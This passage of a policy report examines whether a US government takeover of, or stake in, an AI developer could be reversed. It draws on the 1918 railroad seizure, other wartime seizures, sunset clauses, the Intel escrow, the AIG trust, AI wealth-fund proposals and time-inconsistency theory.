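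The deadline in the 1918 act mattered less than many accounts suggest, because Wilson used his power to return the railroads early. The act's 21-month period began only when the president proclaimed the exchange of treaty ratifications, although Burns writes that it was already running after the armistice. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* notes that the Senate never ratified the peace treaty. The United States made a separate peace with Germany, which President Harding proclaimed in November 1921. If that proclamation had started the 21-month period, federal control could have lasted until August 1923.

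In early 1919 most people expected a treaty within months, so the deadline still forced McAdoo and Hines to ask Congress for more time, and Congress could refuse by doing nothing. The deficits also weakened their position, because the Railroad Administration needed more money from Congress in June 1919. By then Republicans, who were generally hostile to public ownership, controlled both chambers.

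### What did not revert

Congress returned the railroads to private control under heavier regulation than before Wilson took them over. The *Transportation Act of 1920* required a company to get permission from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) before building a new line or abandoning an old one. It also let the ICC redirect cars and traffic between companies and make them share terminals in an emergency.

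The ICC also had to set rates that would give the railroads as a group a fair return, which Congress fixed for the first two years at 5.5 per cent of the value of their property. The ICC could add up to half a percentage point for improvements. A company that earned more than 6 per cent had to pay half of the excess into a public fund and put the other half into a reserve. A company with property worth $100 million and earnings of $8 million had an excess of $2 million, so it paid the government $1 million. The government also guaranteed the companies' earnings for six months after it returned the railroads, which cost it another $536 million by Davis's estimate.

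Congress abolished the payments into the public fund in 1933, but the ICC kept close control of railroad rates until 1980. The government also kept running the inland barge lines it had set up during the war, and did not sell them until 1953.

The act of 1920 did not change the president's power to seize transport in wartime. President Roosevelt seized the railroads for about three weeks from December 1943 to prevent a strike, so Martorelli's (2024) observation that the government did not repeat the experiment in the Second World War is right only about long-term federal operation. President Truman seized the railroads again in August 1950, during another labour dispute, and kept them until May 1952.

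The case only partly supports the ratchet thesis. The government completely gave up running the railroads but regulated them much more closely than before. Some of that regulation would probably have come anyway. Congress had already strengthened the ICC in 1906 and 1910, and Martorelli notes that a congressional committee began studying the railroads' problems in 1916, before the United States entered the war.

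### Other American takeovers

| Business | Period of control | Length | How control ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones and telegraphs | 1 August 1918 to 31 July 1919 | 12 months | Act of Congress |
| North American Aviation's plant near Los Angeles | 9 June to 2 July 1941 | 23 days | The army handed it back after a strike |
| Soft-coal mines | May 1946 to June 1947 | 13 months | The seizure law expired |
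| Most steel mills | 8 April to 2 June 1952 | 55 days | Supreme Court ruling |
| General Aniline and Film | February 1942 to March 1965 | 23 years | Sale of the shares |

**Telephones and telegraphs.** Postmaster General Albert Burleson ran the telephone and telegraph companies during the takeover and had long wanted the government to own them, but he had to give them up after a year. As with the railroads, the companies had kept title to their property, and Congress had tied the end of federal control to a peace treaty but ended it before there was one. Congress let Burleson's rate increases stand for up to four months after the return, which gave the companies time to seek approval from state regulators.

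During the Second World War, the Roosevelt administration seized dozens of plants, mostly to stop strikes or enforce rulings in labour disputes. The existing managers often kept running the business, so little changed beyond a flag and a notice at the gate. A 1943 law required the government to return a seized plant within 60 days after it regained normal efficiency. Control lasted longer when the owner would not cooperate. In April 1944, soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office because he refused to accept a government labour ruling. The government returned the business within two weeks, but the dispute continued, so it seized many of the company's stores again that December and held them until October 1945.

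The coal mines show that a short takeover can have lasting effects. While the government ran them in 1946, Interior Secretary Julius Krug agreed with the miners' union to create a welfare and retirement fund, paid for by a charge on each ton of coal. When the owners got their mines back, they accepted a new contract that kept the fund and doubled the charge.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on his constitutional powers because Congress had declined to give presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had acted unlawfully. The government gave the mills back at once, and the steelworkers went on strike for about seven weeks.

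Because of *Youngstown*, a president who wanted to take over an AI developer would almost certainly need a statute authorizing it. The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property for defense, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. No president seems to have used that power against a software company.

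The government took title to nearly all the shares of **General Aniline and Film**, a maker of dyes and photographic film, because officials believed that the German chemical group I.G. Farben controlled it through a Swiss company. The Swiss company denied this and sued in 1948 to recover the shares. The law barred the government from selling them while the case was pending, until Congress lifted that ban in 1962. The two sides settled in 1963, and the government sold the shares in 1965 for about $329 million.

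Taking title does not always cause such a delay. In December 1918, a month after the armistice, the government auctioned the American business of the German drugmaker Bayer, which it had seized during the war. The sale of General Aniline and Film seems to have taken so long mainly because its ownership was disputed. But the quick sale of Bayer's business did not help the German company, which did not regain full rights to its own name in the United States until 1994.

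### How a seized AI developer would differ

Congress could copy much of the railroad arrangement for an AI developer. It could leave title with the shareholders, keep the company's managers in place and set a date for returning control.

Compensation would be harder to set for AI developers. Railroad owners complained that their payments were based on the three years before the takeover, which had been lean. A three-year average would be far less suitable for a fast-growing AI company. If its operating income had been $1 billion, $4 billion and $16 billion, the average would be $7 billion, less than half of the latest figure. A developer that had lost money in all three years would get nothing. The 1918 act let the president agree on a different payment when past earnings were plainly an unfair measure, and this exception would have to be the standard method for AI developers.

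An AI developer depends heavily on a few of its staff, and they could leave. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former employee of a frontier laboratory, imagines the government forcing one developer to change its models. Three or four senior researchers resign within a month, their teams slow down, investors and customers lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. This thought experiment assumes that rivals remain free to hire. Wilson took over nearly all the main railroads at once, so a train driver who disliked federal management could not easily find a private railroad to work for. If the government took over every frontier developer, researchers would also have fewer places to go, though many could afford to retire or might move abroad. Some would presumably stay because they believed in the work, as many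 physicists did on the wartime atomic bomb project.

The government could keep its promise to return working railroads, even if the track was worn, because railroad equipment lasts. Burns notes that locomotives of the 1918 designs were still in ordinary use a generation later. Jhallard estimates that an AI model would fall behind the best competing models within about three months, so a promise to return a developer in its original condition would be worth very little after 26 months. The government would also have to continue the research and hand over the newer models.

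Somebody would then have to pay for those models. In 1920 Congress let the railroads repay the cost of improvements over ten years, at 6 per cent interest. An AI developer might likewise owe the government billions of dollars for training runs it had not chosen.

When Wilson returned the railroads, the government no longer had them, but a government that had run an AI developer could return the company and still keep copies of its model weights. Congress could order officials to delete the copies, but military users would probably object, and an inspector could not easily prove that none remained on a classified system. The copies would quickly lose commercial value as better models appeared, but the government would also know the company's training methods, which might stay useful for longer.

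### The five questions

The president can usually end a takeover by order, Congress can end it by statute, and a court can void one that has no legal basis. Where owners had kept title, the government returned their businesses within about two years, and sometimes within weeks. The takeover of General Aniline and Film, whose ownership was disputed, lasted 23 years. The government could probably return a seized AI developer as quickly as it returned the railroads if title was undisputed and officials wanted to return it.

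The railroads' operating losses and the six-month earnings guarantee together came to about $1.66 billion, not counting any payment for neglected maintenance. Officials who run a business and workers who gain better pay have reason to prolong a takeover. Owners may too, if the guaranteed payment is more than they could earn themselves. If the government took over only one AI developer, its competitors would also benefit, because they could hire its researchers and win its customers.

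Regulation outlasted federal control of the railroads by decades, and the miners' welfare fund outlasted the seizure of the coal mines. If the government took over an AI developer and later returned it, the hardest effects to reverse would probably be the loss of researchers and the time its competitors had gained. The government would also still have whatever copies and knowledge it chose to keep.

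## Automatic expiry of powers

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it. Some US government powers over companies and citizens have expired this way. But presidents have renewed one national emergency every year since 1980, and one set of export rules stayed in force for almost 17 years after the law behind it lapsed.

### How expiry changes the default

Opponents of an ordinary federal statute have to get a repeal through both chambers of Congress and past the president. If the statute has a sunset clause, its supporters have to do the same to renew it. Sunset clauses matter most for powers the president uses, because he can veto a repeal but not an expiry.

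Some powers end on a fixed date that nobody expects to extend, as the golden shares in Britain's regional electricity companies did in 1995. Others must be renewed periodically, like those in the Defense Production Act. A legislature can also tie expiry to an event, such as the end of a war or emergency, but then somebody has to decide whether the event has happened. Congress made the return of the railroads depend on a peace treaty that the Senate never ratified. Deciding when an "AI emergency" was over would be even harder, because no armistice would mark its end.

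### When an expiry date shortens a power's life

Suppose Congress has a 5 per cent chance of repealing a permanent power in any year. The power survives 12 years with probability 0.95^12, or about 0.54. Now suppose the power expires every four years and Congress renews it 80 per cent of the time. It then needs three renewals, which has probability 0.8^3, or about 0.51, so the expiry date makes almost no difference. If the chance of renewal is only 50 per cent, the probability of survival falls to 0.5^3, or about 0.13.

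| Chance of each renewal | Chance of surviving 12 years | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 0.86 | 80 years |
| 80 per cent | 0.51 | 20 years |
| 50 per cent | 0.13 | 8 years |
| No expiry, 5 per cent annual chance of repeal | 0.54 | 20 years |

An expiry date shortens a power's life only if renewal is in real doubt. With a 95 per cent chance of renewal, the expiring power outlasts the permanent one, because the calculation assumes that Congress never repeals an expiring power early. That could happen if opponents save their effort for the next deadline. If they kept trying, and the 5 per cent chance of repeal still applied every year, the expiring power's chance of survival would be 0.54 × 0.51, or about 0.28, at an 80 per cent renewal rate, and would stay at 0.54 if renewal were certain.

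### National emergencies

Declaring a national emergency gives a president access to about 150 additional powers, according to a count reported in WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Little, writing for the History Channel's website, says Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and required presidents to renew any new emergency every year.

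The president can renew an emergency without a vote in Congress. A message in the Congressional Record (2026) explains that the president must publish a notice within the 90 days before the emergency's anniversary and send it to Congress.

President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979. By June 2026 presidents had continued it 46 times and it was still in effect, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). If each renewal had had a 90 per cent chance, the probability of 46 in a row would have been under 1 per cent. Iran is the oldest case, so it exaggerates the pattern, but the number of emergencies in effect is also high. Aftergood (2019), in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, reports 30 in effect in February 2019 and 21 that had ended.

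Many of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, and a president might review one carefully and decide to keep it. Other renewals are harder to explain as the result of careful review. In March 2026, for example, Trump continued the emergency behind his worldwide tariffs, a month after the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he relied on does not authorise tariffs.

Congress can end an emergency early, but the president can veto its resolution. Trump did so in March 2019, after both chambers voted to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. The House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, about a month before President Biden planned to end it himself. The yearly expiry has had little effect because the president both uses the power and renews it.

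### Surveillance powers

Expiring surveillance powers lapse unless Congress itself renews them, and it has sometimes refused. The Patriot Act of October 2001 gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It set new expiry dates for the other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones. It also set a new date for a related power to monitor suspects with no known link to a terrorist group.

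Congress extended those three powers six times between 2009 and 2019. The renewal of June 2015, which followed a lapse of about two days, also ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Edward Snowden had revealed the programme in 2013, and a federal appeals court had ruled it unlawful in May 2015, so the deadline was only one of several pressures for reform. But because of the deadline, supporters of the collection could not preserve it just by blocking reform, as the underlying power would then have expired.

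The three powers lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the Patriot Act created two of them. The government could still use them in investigations that had already begun. The House had passed a renewal bill a few days before the lapse, but the Senate did not pass its own amended version until May, and Trump then threatened a veto. If the powers had been permanent, the same disagreement would have left them in place.

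Congress has been more willing to renew another power, Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. It did so in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In the 2024 debate, a House amendment to require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages failed in a 212–212 tie. The amendment's supporters might not have got a vote if Section 702 had no expiry date.

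### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to make AI developers report their training runs, has had a sunset clause since 1950. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times, or about once every 17 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Expiry worked best in 1953, near the end of the Korean War. Congress let four of the Defense Production Act's seven titles lapse, including the powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. President Eisenhower had already lifted most price and wage controls, so the expiry mainly stopped later presidents from bringing them back without a new law.

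The remaining titles have survived two lapses in the past 40 years. The first ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and covered the whole Gulf War, during which President George H. W. Bush used other statutes to put military orders first. The second lasted about six weeks in October and November 2025. During that lapse, agencies could not issue new contracts that suppliers had to put ahead of other work, but the law firm Haynes Boone noted that agencies could arguably still place priority orders under existing contracts.

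Since then Congress has renewed the act three times in under a year, each time briefly. Trump signed the latest extension on 2 September 2026 as part of a stopgap funding law, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). As drafted in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the provision is a single sentence that replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026". Most of the act is therefore still in force in early December but is about to expire again. If Congress let it lapse, a president could not use it to impose a reporting duty like Biden's.

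Congress exempted a few sections from expiry. One is the law on foreign investment, so expiry would not affect the US Steel golden share. Another protects companies from lawsuits over contracts they break to fill priority orders.

### The Export Administration Act

The Export Administration Act of 1979 was the legal basis for controls on civilian goods with military uses. It lapsed in August 1994, and President Clinton kept its regulations in force by declaring an emergency under a 1977 law on foreign economic threats. Congress revived the act in November 2000, but only until the following August. When it lapsed again, President George W. Bush declared a new emergency, arguing that the expiry itself gave foreigners unrestricted access to sensitive American technology.

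Presidents renewed that emergency every year until Congress passed a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, in August 2018. The 1979 act had been in force for nine months of the previous 24 years. The Clinton administration wrote and then relaxed its encryption rules during this period, so exporters spent years arguing over controls whose main statute had expired.

The lapse weakened enforcement somewhat, but companies still needed licences. Maximum fines were lower under the emergency law until Congress raised them in 2007, and Commerce's enforcement agents had to work as deputised US marshals because they had lost their own police powers. The emergency also removed much of the pressure on Congress to act. The Senate passed a replacement bill by 85 votes to 14 in September 2001, but the House never passed it.

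This is the most worrying precedent for an AI licence with an expiry date. If a licensing law lapsed, a president could declare foreign access to American models an emergency and keep at least the export part of the licence in force by annual notice. A sunset clause would need to deal with this directly, for example by barring the government from using other powers to continue the expired rules.

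### Proposals for AI powers and government stakes

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced models to take part in government testing before release. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced the same month, would instead give AI companies two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. The rules would apply again unless officials renewed the waiver.

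The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill sponsored by three Republicans and two Democrats, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. The bill would forbid the government from using the act to buy shares if it would end up with 15 per cent or more of a company. Officials would have to try to sell any stake acquired under the act as soon as "commercially feasible". Subsidies would end after a year, with extensions of up to 180 days if the president explained to Congress why the market still could not meet the need.

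The rule on selling shares is much weaker than a fixed deadline, because the officials who hold the stake would judge when a sale was feasible. It would not apply to the Intel stake, because the government acquired that under the CHIPS Act. The bill would also limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. This might have made it harder for Hegseth to threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February 2026, though a president can declare an emergency himself.

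Researchers who study a government-run AGI project have thought more about stopping the work than about ending state control. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints at which such a project would have to halt unless its board approved a case that the next stage was safe. Like a sunset clause, this makes stopping the default, but the government would still be in charge during a halt. The roughly 400 open research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) include how a US national project would end.

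### Forced review and routine renewal

Supporters of sunset clauses argue that a deadline makes legislators review a power they would otherwise ignore. The Defense Production Act offers some evidence for this. Schadlow observed in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (2025) that the approaching expiry had policymakers debating what the act was for, and the House bill followed within months. A committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but Congress then extended the old act unchanged.

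Legislators can also use renewal to expand a power. When Congress renewed the Defense Production Act in 2003, it widened the definition of national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure. More than 50 renewals evidently did not prevent the Act from becoming what the Cato Institute's *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes as a general-purpose tool of economic intervention.

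Deadlines produce hurried bargaining, especially when many fall together. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) notes that government funding and several major programmes all expire on 11 December 2026. The September stopgap passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Those votes are almost no evidence of what members think of the Defense Production Act, because voting no meant risking a government shutdown. In favour of short extensions, the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that they give members time to work on amendments, whereas a five- or six-year renewal saves legislative effort.

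Investors dislike not knowing whether a law will survive. Congress let the federal tax credit for wind power expire three times between 1999 and 2003 before renewing it each time, and new installations fell by more than 70 per cent in each of 2000, 2002 and 2004. Part of each drop occurred because developers had rushed to finish projects before the deadline. An AI developer planning a data centre could face a similar problem with a compute licence that might not exist in three years, although a licence created by executive order would be no more predictable.

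The strongest objection is that a safeguard may lapse when almost nobody wants it to. From 2007 the federal government inspected chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend the programme, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The programme expired, and Congress had still not revived it two years later. An AI testing law could lapse in the same way, even if models had become more dangerous since Congress passed it.

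Automatic expiry can also remove legal protections for companies. A 2015 law that shields them from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed in autumn 2025, along with the Defense Production Act. The law now has the same December deadline as the Act, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

Congress could reduce this risk by putting an expiry date on the government's power to stop or direct a developer, while making protections for the developer, such as confidentiality and compensation, permanent. Safety testing is harder to classify because it both protects the public and gives the government control. One compromise would be to let testing continue for a year after the government's power to block a release expires, which would give Congress time to correct an accidental lapse.

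## Escrowed shares and independent trusts

A government can limit its hold on an AI developer in advance by putting expiry dates on its powers or by placing its shares with a third party. In an escrow, the third party holds the shares and releases them only when stated conditions are met. In a trust, trustees become the legal owners and manage the shares for somebody else's benefit, which separates ownership from day-to-day political control.

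### How the two devices work

To set up an escrow, the company and the government sign a contract with an agent, usually a bank, and one of them deposits the shares. The contract specifies which event releases the shares, who then receives them, and who votes them in the meantime. The agent has almost no discretion and transfers the shares when it receives the agreed proof of the event. The company and the government can normally rewrite the terms if both agree.

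Trustees have much more freedom. They vote the shares and may decide when to sell, within the limits of a founding document and a duty to act for the beneficiary, which could be the treasury or the public. The document also sets out who appoints and removes trustees, who can amend the terms and what ends the trust. A trust doesn't require the shares ever to leave public ownership, so a government that wanted both political distance and an exit would need to combine a trust with an escrow.

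### Intel's escrow

Intel's 2025 agreement with the Commerce Department includes an escrow that moves shares to the government rather than away from it. The 158.74 million escrowed shares correspond to $3.17 billion that the government promised Intel under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Under Intel's *Warrant and Common Stock Agreement* (2025), Commerce receives one share for every $20 the government pays. Until it receives a share, Commerce can't vote it, sell it or profit from it. Intel holds the escrowed shares itself, in its own name, with no independent agent.

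When the payment period ends, Commerce gets half of any shares still in escrow without paying for them, and the other half are cancelled. Intel told investors that this applies whatever the reason for the missing payments, so the government would get free shares even if it had withheld the money itself. If it had paid nothing, it would receive 79.4 million shares, worth about $5 billion at the early December price of $63.

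Paying would still be the better deal at that price. Each $20 gets the government a whole share instead of half of one, so paying is worthwhile whenever a share is worth more than $40. When the two sides signed, Intel's shares traded at about $25, and the government would have done better not to pay. An escrow meant to guarantee an exit would need the opposite default, with the shares returning to the company unless the government met its conditions for keeping them.

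### The AIG trust

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the US central bank that made the rescue loan to AIG, set up a trust for the government's stake on 16 January 2009. That March, AIG issued the trust shares representing about 77.9 per cent of the company, according to the New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions*. Three trustees controlled the shares, and any proceeds would go to the Treasury. The New York Fed gave up any say in how the trustees voted because it wanted to avoid a conflict with its other work, which includes supervising banks.

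The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) required the trustees to decide by majority and barred them from joining AIG's board or managing its business. They could not elect a director who had been an officer, director or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury within the past year. They had to vote for certain changes to AIG's charter, including one that ranked the Treasury's separate investment in AIG ahead of the trust's shares. They could vote as they judged best on everything else. But the agreement included the New York Fed's "nonbinding" view that repaying the government and avoiding disruption to financial markets would also maximise the value of the shares.

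The trustees had less freedom to sell. They had to write a plan for disposing of the shares at the best value, within a reasonable time after AIG's credit line closed and the Treasury no longer held its separate investment. But the New York Fed had to approve each sale after consulting the Treasury.

The trust was controversial, and Yale New Bagehot's *Ad-Hoc Capital Injections* lists the trustees' independence among the points in dispute. Their independence was open to question because the New York Fed chose them and their successors, could disqualify one it reasonably found untrustworthy or neglectful, and controlled the defence of any lawsuit against them. One of the original trustees, Feldberg (2009), told Congress about his earlier career at the New York Fed in *Hearing on the Collapse and Federal Rescue of AIG*. The trust agreement barred current employees of the New York Fed, the Treasury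 and AIG from serving as trustees, but allowed trustees to draw a Federal Reserve pension. When the New York Fed later appointed one of the replacements, it acknowledged that the Treasury had recommended him.

In the trust's defence, someone had to choose the trustees, and people who understood both insurance and financial crises were likely to have worked with the central bank. Officials could have influenced the trustees through these ties, but the ties are not evidence that they did.

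The AIG trust ended on 14 January 2011, after almost two years. The trustees converted its holding into ordinary shares and transferred them to the Treasury, which sold them to investors. The trust had kept officials from voting the shares during the crisis, but it left their sale to the Treasury. The AIG case is therefore much stronger evidence that trusts can limit political control than that they can end public ownership.

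### What the AI proposals provide

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Under the recommendation quoted in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026), policymakers and companies would work out how to fill the fund. It could hold "diversified, long-term assets", including shares in AI companies and in firms that use AI. The quoted passage doesn't specify who would vote the shares or when the fund would sell them.

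Kalash is much more specific about voting. He would keep public stakes small and put them in a separate fund, outside any ministry that regulates AI or buys it. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and it would either take no board seats or fill them with independent people who have a narrow financial mandate. He sets no date or condition for selling. He does recommend escrow, but for safety documentation and essential model infrastructure, so that public services could keep running if a developer failed.

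Suspending the fund's votes gives the remaining shareholders more power. This hardly matters if the fund owns 5 per cent of a developer, but if it owned half and never voted, an investor with just over a quarter of the company could win every ordinary vote.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 could give a fund half of an AI developer. The idea came from *Sharing the Algorithm*, in which law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz propose a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares instead of cash. A publicly managed trust would hold the shares, with limited governance rights. Bearer-Friend told GW Today's *Ask a GW Expert* that he and Polcz had not specified a rate. Sanders chose 50 per cent, so a company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the fund.

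*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, says that a commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans and to push for policies that help them. The president would nominate the commission's seven members from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This would separate the shares from any single department, but the fund would still be an active shareholder. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress. The incoming Democratic majorities would not be enough to pass it either.

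The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah reviewed the share-payment plan, which is sometimes wrongly credited to him. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, he points out that AI companies rarely pay dividends, so a fund that needs cash will have to sell shares. The Sanders fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. If it raised all of that by selling shares and acquired no new ones, its 50 per cent stake would fall to about 30 per cent after ten years and 18 per cent after twenty (50 × 0.95^n per cent after n years). The payments to citizens would therefore gradually reverse public ownership, although they were not designed to do so.

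LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, which supports the tax, argues that a fund this large could sell shares regularly and still keep its influence. That seems right for the first decade or so, because a shareholder with 30 per cent usually has more votes than anyone else. At that level, though, the fund could no longer block a proposal alone.

Avi-Yonah would add a golden share, because he thinks the plan's main value is in regulating the companies. This would make the arrangement much harder to reverse, because the government would keep its vetoes even if the fund sold all its ordinary shares.

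### A hypothetical escrow with automatic return

None of the plans above specifies an escrow that would automatically return shares to a developer. The hypothetical contract below shows how one might work and where it could fail.

A developer worth $100 billion receives $10 billion of public support in an emergency. In return, it issues shares worth 10 per cent of the company to a bank, which acts as escrow agent.

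- **Voting.** Three independent trustees vote the shares.
- **Return.** After five years the bank gives the shares back, the developer cancels them, and the developer repays the $10 billion.
- **Exception.** The government keeps the shares if an expert panel certifies that the developer has seriously broken agreed security rules.
- **Changes.** The government and the developer can amend the contract if both consent.

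Suppose the panel reports a serious breach a month before the return date, and the developer denies it. The bank can't judge AI security, so it will probably keep the shares until a court decides. The AIG agreement similarly allowed its trustees, if they faced conflicting claims, to refuse to act until a court had ruled and all appeals were over. In the invented contract, such a clause would let the government delay the return by starting a dispute. It would be safer to return the shares on the fixed date regardless and let the government sue for compensation afterwards.

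The amendment clause is weak too, even though the developer has to consent. Intel's directors took only days to approve a deal they found unattractive, and a government that controls a developer's export licences could press it to accept another five years. Requiring a vote of the other shareholders would make this harder. The AIG trust had stricter terms, which let the New York Fed and the trustees amend it only to fix defects, deal with unforeseen circumstances or give the trustees more power. But the Federal Reserve's governors in Washington could still revoke the trust by withdrawing their authorisation for it.

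Officials could also influence the trustees without changing the contract. A trustee whose main job is running a company with federal contracts may follow the government's wishes without being told to. Allowing only a court to remove trustees would protect them from dismissal by officials, but would also make a careless or biased trustee hard to replace. The developer could also pressure the trustees, particularly if it paid their fees. AIG advanced the money to pay its trustees, who each earned $100,000 a year.

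The hardest problem is a large change in the developer's value.

| Value of the developer after five years | Value of the escrowed shares | Effect of returning them for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $2 billion | The developer overpays by $8 billion |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | Neither side gains or loses |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | The government gives up $90 billion |

If the developer had become ten times as valuable, officials would have to explain why they were handing $90 billion to private shareholders, and some politicians would promise to stop them. Selling the shares back at market price would avoid this, but the developer might be unable to raise $100 billion. It might work better for the government to return the shares and keep a cash claim on a fifth of the gain, or $18 billion in this case. The government would give up its votes and ownership but keep a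 financial interest in the developer until it was paid.

If the developer had lost most of its value, it would try to avoid taking the shares back. The contract would have to oblige it to, and even then it might not have the $10 billion.

### Permanent funds

An escrow with a return date makes sense only if public ownership should end, but many supporters of AI wealth funds want it to last. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* argues that politicians can end a payment funded by AI profits when it stops being convenient, but that people who own a stake cannot easily lose it. This argument is strong if AI moves a large part of national income from wages to company profits, because citizens would need the income most when they had the least bargaining power.

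A passive fund also eases part of the worry about political control. Similarly, *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the government's lack of a board seat at Intel and its duty to vote mostly with the board eased some critics' fears of undue influence, at least for now.

Critics can reply that even if a fund is independent, the government keeps its other powers over the same companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite Norway's sovereign wealth fund as a precedent, but that fund invests only outside Norway, so the Norwegian government rarely regulates the companies in it. An American AI fund would mainly hold shares in companies that the federal government regulates and buys from. Avi-Yonah also warns that voters would blame the government for harm done by companies it partly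 owned, even if it had no control over them.

The features that keep politicians away from a permanent fund also make it harder to end the fund's ownership of shares. A minister who holds shares directly can sell them, but cannot order a sale if independent trustees hold them under instructions to invest for future generations. The trustees have no reason to sell unless the price is attractive. A developer that faces no interference from the fund has little reason to campaign against it, and citizens who receive a yearly payment from it will defend it.

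A legislature could reduce this problem by capping each holding. Norway's fund, for example, may not own more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any company. The law could let an AI fund start with a larger stake in each developer but require it to sell enough shares to fall below a set percentage within ten years. The fund would invest the proceeds elsewhere so that the payments to citizens could continue.

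## Whether a government can commit in advance to giving up control

A government that takes over an AI developer in an emergency may promise to give it back once the danger has passed. The promise helps at first because investors and researchers are more likely to stay if they expect the company to become independent again. But when the time comes to return the company, it may be far more valuable than anyone expected, and officials may want to keep control. Under US law, the government can commit to paying compensation if it breaks such a promise, but it has no reliable way to guarantee that it will return the company.

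### Time inconsistency

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce today but not the best one to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People build anyway, because they foresee that once the houses exist, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood.

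The general version has two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. The public's first decision, x₁, depends partly on what people expect π₂ to be. The best π₂ to announce at the start satisfies

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The part beginning with ∂x₁/∂π₂ is the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision. By the second period, people have already made that decision, so a government that does what is best from then on ignores this part. Unless this part equals zero, the government chooses a different π₂ from the one it announced.

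This doesn't require dishonesty. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) points out that the problem arises even when households are identical, the government isn't greedy, and no interests conflict.

Suppose a government controls an AI developer and promises to return it to its owners in three years. The owners can invest $20 billion in new computers now, which would add $50 billion to the company's value by then. These figures are invented.

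| Outcome | Gain to the government | Gain to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Owners do not invest | $10 billion | $0 |
| Owners invest, government returns the company | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Owners invest, government keeps the company | $45 billion | −$20 billion |

The government promises to return the company because it would rather have $30 billion than $10 billion. Once the computers are running, it would gain more by keeping the company than by returning it. The owners expect this and do not invest, so the government ends up with $10 billion. The promise is believable only if breaking it would cost the government more than $15 billion.

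A real promise to give up control would be weaker still, because the officials who have to keep it may belong to another party and may never have agreed with it. They may also have a good reason to break it if the danger has not passed.

### What Congress can promise by statute

Congress could pass a law requiring the government to give up control of a developer on a fixed date, but a later Congress could amend the law before then. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), Justice David Souter traced this rule to the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who thought no parliament could bind the next because each had absolute authority. American legislatures have always had less authority because the Constitution limits them.

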